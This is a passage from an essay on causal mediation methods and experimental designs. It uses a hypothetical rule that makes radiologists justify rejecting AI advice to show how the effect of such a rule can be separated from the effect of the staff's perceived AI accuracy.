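The indirect effect is now 4 points without the rule and 2 points with it. Both figures are correct, and which one the hospital needs depends on its question. If it keeps the rule but brings opinions back down to 70%, following should fall by 2 points. If it had raised opinions to 75% another way, without the rule, following would have risen by 4 points. If it drops the rule while opinions stay at 75%, following should fall by 11 points, from 65% to 54%. The controlled direct effect also varies, from 13 points at an opinion of 70% to 5 points at 90%.

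To allow for this, the analyst adds the term k × rule × perceived capability to the last regression, and the indirect effect becomes a × (b + k × t). In the example, k is −0.4. c′ then becomes the rule's predicted effect on someone who thinks the AI is never right, so she can no longer read it as the direct effect. Here it is 41 points, which is meaningless. If she leaves the extra term out and perceived capability is equally spread in the two groups, she gets an average slope of 0.6 and an indirect effect of 3 points, which is wrong for both groups.

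### Yes-or-no choices

The example measures following as a percentage for each radiologist. Many experiments instead record a single choice per person, or analyse each decision separately, so the outcome is yes or no. Analysts then usually use logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes and so keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

The product of coefficients is then in log-odds, and the same value can correspond to very different changes in behaviour. If a × b is 0.2, a radiologist who would otherwise follow the AI 50% of the time becomes 5 percentage points more likely to follow it, while one who would otherwise follow it 90% of the time becomes less than 2 points more likely. A rule that strongly affects behaviour therefore changes the size of the indirect effect in percentage points, even if the regression has no interaction term.

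Subtracting c′ from c doesn't help. Coefficients in a logistic regression tend to get larger as the model accounts for more of the variation in people's choices, so adding perceived capability alters the rule's coefficient even where no mediation is going on. Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, show that with such models the product and the difference disagree, and that neither reliably recovers the average indirect effect. They recommend simulation instead:

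1. Fit one model that predicts perceived capability from the rule, and another that predicts the choice from the rule and perceived capability.
2. Draw a set of plausible coefficients for both models, to reflect sampling error.
3. For each person, simulate the opinion she would hold with the rule and without it. Then, with her rule status fixed, simulate her choice under each opinion and average the differences across people.
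4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or so, and report the average and the middle 95%.

This approach gives estimates in percentage points. Researchers applied it to a trial in which 1,801 unemployed Americans received either job-search workshops or a booklet of tips, to test whether the workshops helped people into work by making them more confident about looking for it. They used a bootstrap to estimate the sampling error. The workshops raised the share working more than 20 hours a week by an estimated 6.1 points, of which only 0.4 came through confidence, though the intervals for both figures included zero.

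Researchers often report such a result as a proportion, here about 6%. In the radiologists' experiment it would be 4/15, or 27%. The proportion is unstable when the total effect is small, and it makes no sense when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

### Why randomising the rule is not enough

The hospital group assigned the rule at random, so the 15-point rise in following and the 5-point rise in perceived capability are both fair estimates of the rule's effects. Random assignment does not make the slope of 0.8 a fair estimate, because the slope comes from comparing radiologists who have the same rule status but different opinions of the AI's capability, and those opinions were not assigned at random.

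Some people are more inclined than others to defer to any advice they get. A radiologist with this tendency may think well of the AI and also follow it often, even if her opinion of it isn't why she follows it. Suppose that a radiologist whose forecast is 10 points above her colleague's follows the AI 8 points more often, which is the slope of 0.8, but that only 2 of those 8 points result from her opinion and the other 6 from her general tendency to defer. The true slope is then 0.2, the indirect effect is 5 × 0.2 = 1 point, and the direct effect is 14 points. The regressions would still give an indirect effect of 4 points and a direct effect of 11. A larger experiment would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

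Imai, Keele and Yamamoto call the assumption that rules this out sequential ignorability. It has two lines:

{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X = x

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X = x

T is the rule status a person actually receives, X stands for background characteristics recorded beforehand, ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "among people with". The top line requires that, among radiologists with the same background, those who get the rule don't differ in any relevant way from those who don't. Random assignment of the rule ensures this. The bottom line requires that, among radiologists with the same background and rule status, opinions of the AI are as good as randomly assigned, so that those who think highly of it would otherwise have behaved just like those who don't. Random assignment of the rule doesn't ensure this, because it spreads the deferential radiologists evenly between the two groups,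 but within each group they still tend to think more highly of the AI.

The assumption also requires overlap, meaning that radiologists with the rule and those without it must both have some chance of holding each level of opinion. If everyone with the rule forecast more than 72% and everyone without it forecast less, the analyst would have no radiologists with the same opinion to compare across the groups. Her estimate would then depend entirely on extending a straight line beyond the data in each group.

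No test on the experiment's data can show whether opinion or deference produces the slope of 0.8, because the slope would be the same either way. The researcher can make the assumption more believable by first measuring factors likely to affect both opinion and behaviour. Imai, Keele and Tingley adjusted the job-search analysis for each person's depression before the workshops, along with education, income, previous occupation and several other characteristics. The hospital group could have every radiologist work through a practice set with the AI before assigning the rule, and then compare radiologists who followed the advice about equally often on that set. That would remove much of the influence of deference, but not of anything else that affects both opinion and behaviour.

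### Noisy, flattering and late answers

A forecast is an imperfect record of what someone believes. Some radiologists will pick a round number, or misread the question. Random error of this kind leaves the average rise of 5 points alone but flattens the slope, because part of the variation in the forecasts has nothing to do with belief and so can't predict behaviour. In a straight-line model

measured slope = true slope × share of the variation in forecasts that is real

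where the variation is among radiologists with the same rule status. If half of it is noise, a measured slope of 0.8 implies a true one of 1.6. The indirect effect would then be 8 points and the direct effect 7, so perceived capability would explain more than half of the rise in following and not about a quarter. A noisy questionnaire thus makes people look more driven by the rule and less by their beliefs than they are. Asking for the forecast twice, in different forms, gives the analyst some idea of how noisy the answers are.

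Ratings can also be biased in one direction. If 3 of the 5 points were given only to please management, the rule would have raised real opinion by 2 points and the indirect effect would be 1.6. Paying participants for accurate ratings should reduce this bias, but most experiments don't.

The timing of the belief questions matters at least as much. A mediator has to come before the outcome, but researchers often ask about beliefs at the end of the session to avoid influencing participants' choices. By then, making those choices may have changed what participants believe. For example, a radiologist who has just accepted the AI's readings on two of three disputed scans has a motive to think those readings were good.

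Suppose opinions have no effect on following, and each extra point of following raises the opinion a radiologist later reports by a third of a point. The rule raises following by 15 points, so it raises reported opinion by 5. If the other influences on opinion vary a little over half as much as following does, the last regression gives a slope of 0.8. An analyst would again report an indirect effect of 4 points, although the true effect is zero.

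A well-known experiment on news coverage has this weakness. In 1997 Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed 136 students one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which treated it either as a free-speech issue or as a threat to public order. After the broadcast, they measured the students' tolerance for the Klan's speeches and rallies, and then their concern for public order, the supposed mediator. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, who reanalysed the data, acknowledge that another psychologist might expect views of the rally to influence general attitudes instead.

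Asking early has drawbacks too. A radiologist who has just made a forecast may try to act consistently with it, and her forecast won't reflect what she later learns about the AI. Researchers could split the session into blocks, ask before each one, and relate each forecast only to the choices that follow. But her choices in one block may affect both her next forecast and her next choices, which would introduce new confounding between the two.

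### Felt obligation, effort and other linked mediators

The choice of mediator depends on the theory being tested. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto give the example of parents who have a child vaccinated against flu and sign a form acknowledging the risks. A virologist who wants to explain why some vaccinated children still catch flu would study antibodies. A social scientist might study the form, since it could put parents off the second dose. Each researcher's direct effect includes any effect that runs through the other's mediator.

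A rule about AI advice has several such mediators, and some affect each other. If the rule leads a radiologist to check less, for instance, she may come to think the AI is more accurate, and she also has less evidence to weigh against its advice. A radiologist who feels obliged to comply may also persuade herself that the AI deserves to be followed.

Checking effort, like deference, affects both a radiologist's opinion of the AI and whether they follow its advice, but unlike deference, it is changed by the rule. This violates sequential ignorability, and measuring background characteristics can't fix it, because the X in the assumption may contain only variables that precede the rule. Even if the software records how long each radiologist looks at each scan, the analyst can't simply add those times to X.

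She can get an answer if she also assumes that the controlled direct effect of the rule is the same at every level of perceived capability. She then only needs to record viewing time and adjust for it, provided that nothing else interferes. In a linear model, she adds viewing time to the regression that estimates b and leaves it out of the one that estimates a. The assumption fails in the example where the slope is 0.8 without the rule and 0.4 with it. Critics have called it unrealistic, and the model of penalties in the previous section gives a reason to agree, because a person who faces a heavy enough penalty obeys regardless of how capable they think the AI is.

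A less ambitious option is to treat opinion, obligation and effort as one bundle and estimate how much of the rule's effect passes through any of them. Links among the three then no longer matter, but anything else that affects both the bundle and the outcome still does. This estimate is of limited use to the hospital, because correcting an inflated opinion and getting radiologists to look at the scans again are different tasks. A controlled direct effect is also easier to defend, since researchers can estimate it without the further assumption if they have measured the things that affect both opinion and following.

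### Testing how much hidden influence it would take

Since the data can't confirm that opinions are as good as random, researchers can ask how wrong the assumption would have to be before their conclusion changed. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto measure the violation by ρ, the correlation between the error in the regression for perceived capability and the error in the last regression for following. If deferential radiologists both rate the AI more highly and follow it more often than the regressions predict, ρ is positive. Under sequential ignorability it is zero. For any assumed value of ρ,

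indirect effect = a × (s_Y / s_M) × [ r − ρ × √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²)) ]

Among radiologists with the same rule status, s_Y is the standard deviation of following, s_M is the standard deviation of perceived capability, and r is the correlation between following and perceived capability. The analyst can calculate everything on the right-hand side from the data except ρ, for which she has to assume a value.

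Suppose following has a standard deviation of 20 points, perceived capability has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between them is 0.4. The slope of following on perceived capability is then 0.4 × 20/10 = 0.8.

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect (points) | Direct effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 11.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 12.9 |
| 0.31 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 15.0 |
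| 0.5 | −1.3 | 16.3 |

In the case where deference inflates a true slope of 0.2, ρ is 0.31. The indirect effect is zero when ρ equals r, which is 0.4 here.

Most people find it hard to judge whether a ρ of 0.4 is large, but ρ² is easier to interpret. It equals the share of the unexplained variation in perceived capability that the hidden factor accounts for, multiplied by the share it accounts for in following advice. To cancel the indirect effect, deference would have to account for, for example, 40% of the unexplained variation in both, or 20% in one and 80% in the other. If the practice set shows that the most deferential radiologists differ from the rest by much less than this, the finding looks fairly safe.

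Published results vary in how much unmeasured confounding they can withstand, and there is no agreed threshold for a safe result. In the Klan experiment, the public-order report lowered tolerance by 0.54 points, of which 0.51 apparently passed through concern about public order. That indirect effect would disappear only at a ρ of −0.68. In the job-search trial, Imai, Keele and Tingley found a small fall in depression through increased confidence. That effect would disappear at a ρ of −0.165 or −0.245, depending on whether they calculated it for people with the workshops or without. After allowing for sampling error, they could not distinguish it from zero at a ρ of only −0.06 or −0.09.

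The direction of the hidden influence also matters. In the Klan experiment, the obvious candidate was political ideology, because conservatives tend to care more about public order and are in some instances more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. That would make ρ positive and the true indirect effect larger than the estimate, so it doesn't undermine the finding. In the radiologists' experiment, the obvious candidate is deference, which makes the estimate too large.

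This analysis covers only hidden factors that come before the rule. It doesn't account for checking effort or a sense of obligation that the rule creates, or correct for beliefs recorded after the choices.

### Is the exercise worth it?

In *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?*, the political scientists Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) warned psychologists against expecting much from mediation analysis. When researchers observe the mediator without manipulating it, the estimates are likely to be biased, for the reasons that the deference example illustrates. They welcomed the growing use of experiments that manipulate mediators, but argued that some threats to valid inference remain even then. They made the case to a wider audience in *Enough Already about "Black Box" Experiments: Studying Mediation Is More Difficult than Most Scholars Suppose* (2010).

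Differences between people cause a problem that experiments don't remove. Suppose the rule raises perceived capability by 10 points among junior radiologists, who are too afraid of their supervisors for their own opinions to affect what they do. The rule doesn't change senior radiologists' opinions, but those opinions strongly affect what they do, with a slope of 1.6. If half the staff are junior, the rule raises opinion by 5 points on average and the average slope is 0.8. Multiplying these gives an estimated indirect effect of 4 points, but the true indirect effect is zero for every radiologist. Randomly assigning opinions as well as the rule would produce the same averages and therefore the same error. A researcher could catch the problem by analysing juniors and seniors separately, if she thought of it, but people may also differ in ways that aren't recorded. The calculation with ρ doesn't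 help either, because it uses one slope for everybody.

Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, accept most of the criticism. They agree that randomising both the treatment and the mediator isn't sufficient, and that no statistical method can supply information missing from the data. The earlier paper by Imai, Keele and Yamamoto had already proved that, in a linear model with a randomised treatment, if researchers assume nothing about how opinions arise, the data are compatible with an indirect effect of any size, positive or negative. They disagree with the critics about what to do next. They consider mechanisms "too important to abandon", and want researchers to state the assumption, show how the answer changes as it fails, and look for designs that rely on it less.

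Their reply is persuasive when a decision doesn't depend on the exact figure. Deference could shrink the radiologists' indirect effect from 4 points to 1 or 0, but most of the 15-point rise would still have some other cause, so the hospital would be right to look beyond its staff's opinion of the AI. Noise in the forecasts threatens that decision more, because it could mean the indirect effect is really 8 points. A table of values for ρ would not show this, so a researcher who published one without checking how reliable the forecasts were could make a fragile conclusion look well tested.

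## Which experiments can separate the effect of a rule from that of perceived capability?

Mediation analysis needs an assumption about why some radiologists think better of the AI than others do. Researchers can avoid part of that assumption by changing the radiologists' opinions directly. Irlenbusch (2026) argues in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experimental economics, that experiments suit such questions because they can vary incentives and information and so separate beliefs from preferences. In the hospital, the incentive is the box and the information is the AI's record on past scans.

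### Crossing the rule with practice

Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 radiologists from many hospitals. Each radiologist reads some archived scans without the AI, and the researchers pick a scan on which her reading differs from the AI's. They randomly assign whether she will have to type a reason if she rejects the AI's advice. Independently, they randomly assign whether she first practises on 50 other scans, seeing after each one whether the AI was right. The AI is right on 40 of them. She then sees the AI's advice on the disputed scan and decides whether to follow it.

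This factorial design combines each version of the rule with each version of the information, giving four groups of 500 people each.

| Share who follow the AI | No rule | Rule | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy information | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Practice with an AI that is right 80% of the time | 58% | 70% | 12 points |

The 15 points are the total effect of the rule. If practice leaves everyone believing that the AI is right 80% of the time, the rule can't act by changing that belief, and the 12 points are the controlled direct effect at an opinion of 80%. The part that disappears when everyone's opinion is fixed is called the eliminated effect:

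eliminated effect = total effect − controlled direct effect

Here the difference is 15 − 12, or 3 points. The calculation doesn't compare radiologists who happened to hold different opinions of the AI, so deferential people who both admire the AI and obey it can't bias the result. The conclusion that 3 of the 15 points pass through perceived capability is correct only if the rule has the same effect on people whatever they think of the AI.

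### What the eliminated effect contains

The eliminated effect is the sum of an indirect effect and an interaction:

eliminated effect = indirect effect with the rule in force + (direct effect at the opinion held without the rule − direct effect at the fixed opinion)

Suppose that without practice, radiologists expect the AI to be right on 70% of scans if they don't have the rule and on 75% if they do. Either of the two sets of potential outcomes in the table would produce the experiment's four percentages.

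| Share who would follow the AI | Opinion of 70% | Opinion of 75% | Opinion of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction: without the rule | 50% | 53% | 58% |
| No interaction: with the rule | 62% | 65% | 70% |
| Interaction: without the rule | 50% | 54% | 58% |
| Interaction: with the rule | 60% | 65% | 70% |

Without an interaction, the rule adds 12 points at every opinion, and the indirect effect is 65 − 62, or 3 points, which is also the eliminated effect. With an interaction, the rule adds 10 points at an opinion of 70% and 12 points at 80%. The indirect effect is then 65 − 60, or 5 points, and subtracting 2 points for the interaction again gives an eliminated effect of 3 points.

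The difference could be 3 points even if the rule has no indirect effect. Perhaps the rule leaves everyone's opinion of the AI at 70%, but has less effect on people who think highly of the AI because they seldom want to override it. The rule would then add 15 points at an opinion of 70% and 12 at 80%. Researchers should therefore ask the radiologists who didn't practise to forecast the AI's accuracy. If those with the rule forecast no higher accuracy than those without it, an interaction is the more likely explanation for the 3 points.

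The hospital may not need to divide the 3 points. If it plans to give everyone the practice, it can expect, based on the experiment, that the rule will raise following by 12 points instead of 15, whatever the reason for the difference. Dividing them matters more if the hospital wants to know whether the rule misled its staff about the AI.

Researchers can test for an interaction between the rule and expected accuracy by adding practice sets on which the AI is right 60%, 70% or 90% of the time. If the rule has the same average effect after every set, the test finds no interaction. But the eliminated effect equals the indirect effect only if the interaction is absent for each person, and opposite interactions can cancel out in the average. Suppose the rule's direct effect on senior radiologists is 8 points if they expect 70% accuracy and 16 if they expect 80%, while for juniors it is 16 and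 8. If half the staff are junior, the average direct effect is 12 points at both levels, so the experiment shows an eliminated effect of 3 points out of a total effect of 15. But if seniors expect 70% and juniors expect 80% without the rule or any practice, the direct effect at those expectations is 8 points for everyone, and the indirect effect is 7.

### How many people it takes

A difference of 3 points is also hard to measure. The uncertainty in the eliminated effect combines the uncertainty in all four cells:

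95% margin = 1.96 × √[(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.58 × 0.42 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 500] = 0.085

With 500 people per cell and one decision each, the margin is about 8.5 points, so practice could plausibly eliminate anywhere from −5.5 to 11.5 points of the rule's effect. The margin for the rule's effect in each row is about 6 points. The experiment would therefore show that the rule works with and without practice, but not whether practice changes its effect. This unclear result would not be evidence that perceived capability plays no part, since perceived capability could account for most of the 15 points.

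Reducing the margin of error to 3 points would take about 4,000 people per cell. An 80% chance of detecting a true eliminated effect of 3 points would require about 8,100 per cell, or more than 32,000 in all, and a study could not realistically recruit that many radiologists.

Asking each person for more decisions narrows the margin, but only up to a point. If each radiologist makes 20 decisions, and any two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the margin with 500 people per cell falls to about 4.1 points. Even an unlimited number of decisions would only reduce it to 3.8, because the radiologists still differ from each other. Most laboratory studies can therefore detect a large eliminated effect but can't rule out a small one.

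### Does practice fix an opinion?

The researchers use scored practice because stating an accuracy figure doesn't determine what people believe, as the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues showed. Practice gives people evidence, but some will finish it expecting 75% accuracy and others 85%, and the rule may still influence those expectations.

Perceived capability looks less important than it is if practice only partly removes the difference in opinion of the AI's capability between people with and without the rule. Suppose the rule has a direct effect of 11 points and an indirect effect of 4, with no interaction, and practice halves that difference. Among those who practised, the rule then raises following by 13 points instead of 15. The eliminated effect is 2 points, half the true indirect effect. Paid forecasts after the practice would show whether a difference in opinion remains.

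Practice can also change people's opinions of their own ability. Irlenbusch describes research in which managers failed to delegate hiring decisions to a better algorithm because they overestimated their own ability, and delegated more once they had feedback on their own errors. Similarly, a radiologist who works through 50 scored scans learns about her own mistakes as well as the AI's. To separate these effects, the researchers can have all participants read the same 50 scans and see their own scores, but show the AI's results to only half of the participants.

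She may also notice that the AI tends to mistake old scars for nodules, and then override it on scars while trusting it elsewhere. A running total of the AI's correct readings would reveal less about where the AI errs than scan-by-scan results, although she may find it less convincing. The practice set should also contain a realistic share of scans on which radiologists and the AI disagree, because an AI that is right on 80% of all scans may be right on far fewer of the disputed ones.

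Researchers can vary accuracy honestly by using two real versions of the AI, one more accurate than the other. They can then test everyone on scans for which both versions give the same advice. Choosing 50 scans that make a single version look more accurate than it is would mislead participants, and those who suspected it would discount what they had seen.

### Parallel, crossover and encouragement designs

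*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) describes four ways to learn about an indirect effect by intervening on the mediator. The factorial experiment with several levels of practice is close to the paper's parallel design. The table applies all four designs to the hospital's rule.

| Design | What the researchers randomise | What they can estimate | What they must assume |
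|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | The rule alone in one experiment; the rule and each person's opinion in another | The average indirect effect | The rule and opinion don't interact for anyone |
| Crossover | Whether each person starts with or without the rule; everyone then switches, with opinions held at their earlier level | The average indirect effect | Nothing carries over from the first period |
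| Parallel encouragement | As in the parallel design, but with a push towards a higher or lower opinion | A range for the indirect effect | The push moves nobody the wrong way |
| Crossover encouragement | The starting condition, and who gets a push towards their earlier opinion after the switch | The average indirect effect among people the push can move | Nothing carries over, and the push moves nobody the wrong way |

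All four designs also depend on consistency, the assumption from the previous section that an opinion has the same effect wherever it came from. Imai and colleagues warn that if this assumption is false, the second experiment in a parallel design provides no information about the mechanism.

Without the no-interaction assumption, a parallel design can give only a range of possible indirect effects. To see how wide such ranges are, Imai and colleagues simulated a population based on a real experiment, in which a negative news story about immigration with a picture of a Latino man made readers more anxious and more opposed to immigration. In the simulated population, anxiety raised opposition by 30 percentage points among people who saw the story. Randomising the story alone would show only that this effect was between −18 and 83 points. A parallel design would narrow the range to between 9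 and 69, which is enough to tell that the effect is positive but not whether it is large. For people who didn't see the story, the true effect was close to zero and the parallel design couldn't determine its sign.

The crossover design gives a single estimate even when the rule and opinion interact. Suppose a radiologist starts with the rule, expects the AI to be right on 75% of scans and follows it 65% of the time. The researchers then remove the rule while keeping her opinion at 75%, and she follows the AI 54% of the time. Another radiologist starts without the rule, with an opinion of 70%, and follows the AI 50% of the time. When the researchers impose the rule and hold her opinion at 70%, she follows it 61% of the time. If these two represent the average of each group,

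indirect effect without the rule = 54 − 50 = 4 points

indirect effect with the rule = 65 − 61 = 4 points

An ordinary experiment would not reveal the 54% or the 61%. But the two-period design depends on the radiologist reacting to the second period as if the first had not happened. After a month of typing reasons, she may have stopped looking closely at scans that the AI has marked, or she may be so relieved to work without the box that she overrides the AI more than she otherwise would. The researchers can test for carry-over by not trying to change some people's opinions in the second period and comparing them with people who had the same rule status in the first.

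Holding an opinion fixed is harder. Imai and colleagues illustrate the crossover design with discrimination in hiring, where the mediator is an applicant's qualifications. Researchers could take the real résumés of Black applicants and send some to employers unchanged and others with only the name replaced by one that sounds white. The qualifications stay the same because they are on paper. Sending the two versions to different employers also avoids carry-over. Researchers can't copy a radiologist's opinion of the AI from one period to the next in this way.

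The encouragement designs are for cases where researchers can influence opinions but not set them. In a parallel encouragement design, some radiologists might read a favourable report on the AI, others a critical one, and others nothing. Researchers then sort each radiologist's opinion into one of two categories, such as whether or not she thinks the AI reads scans better than she does. In the immigration simulation, this design gave a range of 3 to 72 points for the whole population, slightly wider than the parallel design's. Among people whose anxiety the encouragement could change, the range was 9 to 69 points.

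The push can have the opposite of its intended effect on some people. Psychologists sometimes ask participants to write about a frightening memory to make them anxious, but Imai and colleagues note that writing about an emotion can also relieve it. Similarly, a sceptical radiologist might see a glowing report on the AI as salesmanship and think less of the AI.

In a crossover encouragement design, radiologists switch between working with and without the rule, and researchers encourage some of them, chosen at random, to return to their earlier opinion of the AI. For example, a radiologist who thought well of the AI under the rule might read a favourable report about it after the rule ends. The design gives an estimate only for radiologists who would return to their earlier opinion if encouraged but not otherwise, and the hospital can't identify them individually. Its advantage is that researchers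 can check for carry-over using the radiologists who receive no encouragement.

Researchers often analyse information experiments more simply, by dividing the change in behaviour by the change in belief. Vilfort and Zhang (2023) show that some versions of this calculation can give negative weight to some people's effects when the comparison group receives no information. Suppose, for example, that half the radiologists expect the AI to be right 60% of the time and half expect 90%, and practice brings them all to 80%. The sceptics' estimates rise by 20 points and they follow the AI 4 points more often, while the enthusiasts' estimates fall by 10 points and they follow it 10 points less often. On average, estimates rise by 5 points and following falls by 3. The resulting slope of −0.6 suggests that a better opinion of the AI makes people follow it less, although the opposite is true of everyone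 in the experiment. If every group receives an accuracy figure, and the figures differ between groups, the difference in beliefs is more likely to have the same direction for everyone.

### What the rule tells people

With random assignment, the groups with and without the rule start with similar beliefs, but people may then draw conclusions from the rule itself. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of an experiment information equivalent if the difference between them doesn't change people's beliefs about background features of the situation.

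The researchers tested this with 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. The country was randomly described as a democracy or not, and participants were asked what they believed about ten background features, including its region, wealth, religion and past alliance with the United States. In the basic version, participants who read about a democracy had different beliefs about all ten features from those who read about a non-democracy. Any difference in support for an attack could therefore have come from imagining, say, a rich Christian ally, rather than from the democracy label itself.

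A radiologist may likewise conclude from the box that the AI is better than she thought. That belief is part of the indirect effect the researchers want to measure. But she may instead conclude that the hospital has just lost a lawsuit over a missed cancer, or that the scans in the study are unusually difficult. The influence of these other beliefs would be counted in the direct effect, and the researchers might mistake it for the burden of typing.

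Dafoe and colleagues tried several remedies. Asking people to think about the situation in general terms did little. Specifying the country's alliances and trade reduced the differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones, but not about other features. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided whether the country was a democracy. In it, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and the president either survived, or died and left the way open for a military coup.

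The hospital can toss a coin to decide which radiologists must give reasons, and tell everyone it did so, without inventing a story. A radiologist who knows she was chosen by chance learns nothing about the AI from the requirement. She may wonder why the hospital is interested in such a rule at all, but so will her colleagues who aren't subject to it.

Comparing a rule assigned by coin toss with the same rule chosen by a department head can measure how much of the effect comes from what staff infer from the choice. The researchers could ask the heads of many departments, who have seen the AI's record, whether they want the box. They would then randomly select some departments to get what the head asked for and decide the others by a coin toss, telling staff which procedure was used. Suppose that in departments whose heads wanted the box, staff follow the AI 65% of the time if they know the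 head chose it, 61% if they have it because of the toss, and 50% if the toss left them without it. The box itself then adds 11 points, and knowing that an informed person chose it adds another 4.

*Sanctions that signal* (Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, 2013) made this kind of comparison in a game where a group does well only if every member makes an effort. Either the experimenter imposed a penalty for low effort, or a participant who knew how much effort the others had made chose to impose it. When a participant chose the penalty, cooperative participants took it as a bad sign about the others' effort, which significantly reduced its effect. In a hospital, radiologists might instead take a rule as praise for the AI, which could strengthen the rule's effect. In either case, a rule may have a different effect when a researcher imposes it on participants than when a manager adopts it.

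The announcement should include the odds. Dafoe and colleagues told 1,003 people that a hypothetical employer allocated subsidised childcare places by lottery, and then that they had won or lost. Winners and losers still differed in their beliefs about the employer. The researchers had not stated the chance of winning, so winners could have assumed that there were many places and losers that there were few. A radiologist who doesn't know that half her colleagues have the box might likewise draw conclusions from getting it.

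The researchers can check the remedy with questions about facts the rule couldn't have changed. Dafoe and colleagues asked what the country had been like ten years earlier. The hospital could ask how accurate the AI was last year, before the box existed. If radiologists with the box give higher figures, they have inferred something about the AI's accuracy from it.

Announcing a coin toss may, however, weaken the rule. Some people follow rules out of respect for whoever made them, and a radiologist might feel less bound by a rule chosen by coin toss. The experiment would then underestimate the box's effect as an ordinary hospital policy. Comparing these departments with those whose heads chose the box would also help here, but any difference could come from the head's authority or from a better opinion of the AI. The radiologists' forecasts would help distinguish between these two explanations.

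### Private and observed choices

None of these designs shows what the direct effect consists of. To find out, researchers can vary the consequences of overriding the AI without changing the AI or anyone's information about it. Almog did this by hiding some freelancers' use of AI from the person rating them. The hospital's rule combines the effort of typing a reason with the knowledge that someone may read it. To separate these, the software could require typing on a random half of scans and send the decisions on an independently chosen half to a supervisor.

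Suppose radiologists follow the AI 50% of the time with no typing and no supervisor watching, 59% with typing alone, 54% with a supervisor alone, and 65% with both. The effort of typing raises following by 9 points and being observed raises it by 4. Combining them adds another 2, perhaps because people worry about how their reasons will read. A hospital with these results could keep its records and remove most of the effect by shortening the form.

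The researchers can also randomise when the radiologist learns that a decision is private, either before she opens the scan or after she has looked at it. If she follows the AI more often when she learns afterwards, this suggests that expecting to be watched made her check less.

Private choices are useful only if participants believe they are private. In a department of eight, a supervisor may be able to guess who disagreed, so the researchers should store decisions without names and explain to participants how they do this. They should also use archived scans, since no hospital should let doctors make unrecorded decisions about current patients.

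### A full protocol

A study that combines these designs could run as follows.

1. Before any random draw, each radiologist reads 100 archived scans without the AI. The researchers know the correct answers and record hers.
2. A coin toss, announced with its odds, decides whether she must give reasons for rejecting advice. A separate draw decides whether she sees the AI's results during practice.
3. She forecasts how often the AI will be right, both overall and on scans where they disagree. The researchers pay for either one forecast or one decision, picked at random, so she can't use her forecasts to insure against bad decisions. A random fifth of participants skip the forecasts, which shows whether making them affects later behaviour.
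4. She sees the 100 scans again with advice. For each scan, a random draw decides whether the advice is right, at the rate she saw in practice.
5. Halfway through, another announced toss lifts the rule for half of those who have it. Everyone forecasts again and continues.
6. The researchers compare the groups as the tosses created them, and keep everyone in the analysis.

Randomising whether advice is correct separates the effect of bad advice from that of hard scans. An AI usually makes its mistakes on hard scans, where the radiologist is also least sure of herself, so she might often follow wrong advice because the scans are hard. The researchers can collect right and wrong readings of the same scan from different versions of the AI, and tell participants that the advice comes from several versions. They can then see whether the rule makes people accept good advice, bad advice or both,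 but they should plan for the small number of informative scans. If a radiologist is initially right on 70 of 100 scans and the advice is right 80% of the time, then on average she will be wrong and receive right advice on 24 scans, and be right and receive wrong advice on only 14.

The trials after the rule ends show how much of its effect depends on the rule remaining in force. Suppose that in the second half of the study, radiologists who never had the rule follow the AI 50% of the time, those who keep it 65%, and those who have just lost it 53%. Then 12 points of the rule's 15-point effect disappeared when it ended. The other 3 could come from a better opinion of the AI, habit or a lingering sense of duty. If the radiologists who lost the rule make forecasts no higher than those who never had it, a better opinion is an unlikely explanation.

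The first readings come before the coin toss because the rule might change them. Many experiments ask for a first answer after the treatment has begun and then analyse only the cases where that answer differed from the AI's. Suppose a radiologist without the rule disagrees with the AI on 30 of 100 scans and switches to its answer on 15. With the rule, she takes less care over her first readings, so she disagrees on 10 more scans, but she switches on all 10 of those when she sees the advice. Her switch rate rises from 50% (15/30) to 63% (25/40), even though her final answers match the AI's on 85 scans in both cases. Selecting people by any other answer given after the treatment has begun, such as whether they remember the advice correctly, can create similar problems.

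*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026) reports a registered trial with people in leadership roles that avoided this selection. The trial had no compliance rule, but tested whether good experiences with AI advice make people more willing to accept bad advice. The treatment group received helpful advice on valuing a warehouse and judging a job candidate, while the control group handled both cases without AI advice. Everyone then decided whether to continue a failing software project, saw misleading advice to complete and launch it, and could revise their answer.

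The main outcome is how far each person moved towards or away from the AI's recommendation. Rønning planned to include every eligible participant, even those who had chosen the recommended option before seeing the advice. The main analysis doesn't adjust for each person's first answer, because the earlier advice might have affected it. The trial ended with 102 eligible leaders, about half the planned number, and its results are not yet public. With groups of 53 and 49, the 95% margin of error for a difference in the share who accept the bad advice could be up to 19 points.

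The main outcome still depends on the first answer, because it is the final answer minus the first. The helpful messages in the trial warned people about specific biases. If the warnings made the treatment group more sceptical of the failing project from the start, its members would begin further from the AI's recommendation and have more room to move towards it. They could then move more than the control group without accepting the bad advice any more often. Rønning also planned to compare the share of each group that ended on the recommended option, and that comparison doesn't have this problem.

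## What happens when people are told to follow AI advice or to justify departing from it?

The best field evidence on compliance rules comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. Starting in June 2011, a state law recommended that judges release most defendants without money bail and required judges who disagreed to give a reason. The recommendations were based on risk assessments that judges could already hear, so the law mainly changed the consequences of a decision, not the prediction behind it. But it also affected how often judges heard the prediction, and perhaps how seriously they took it.

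### The Kentucky law

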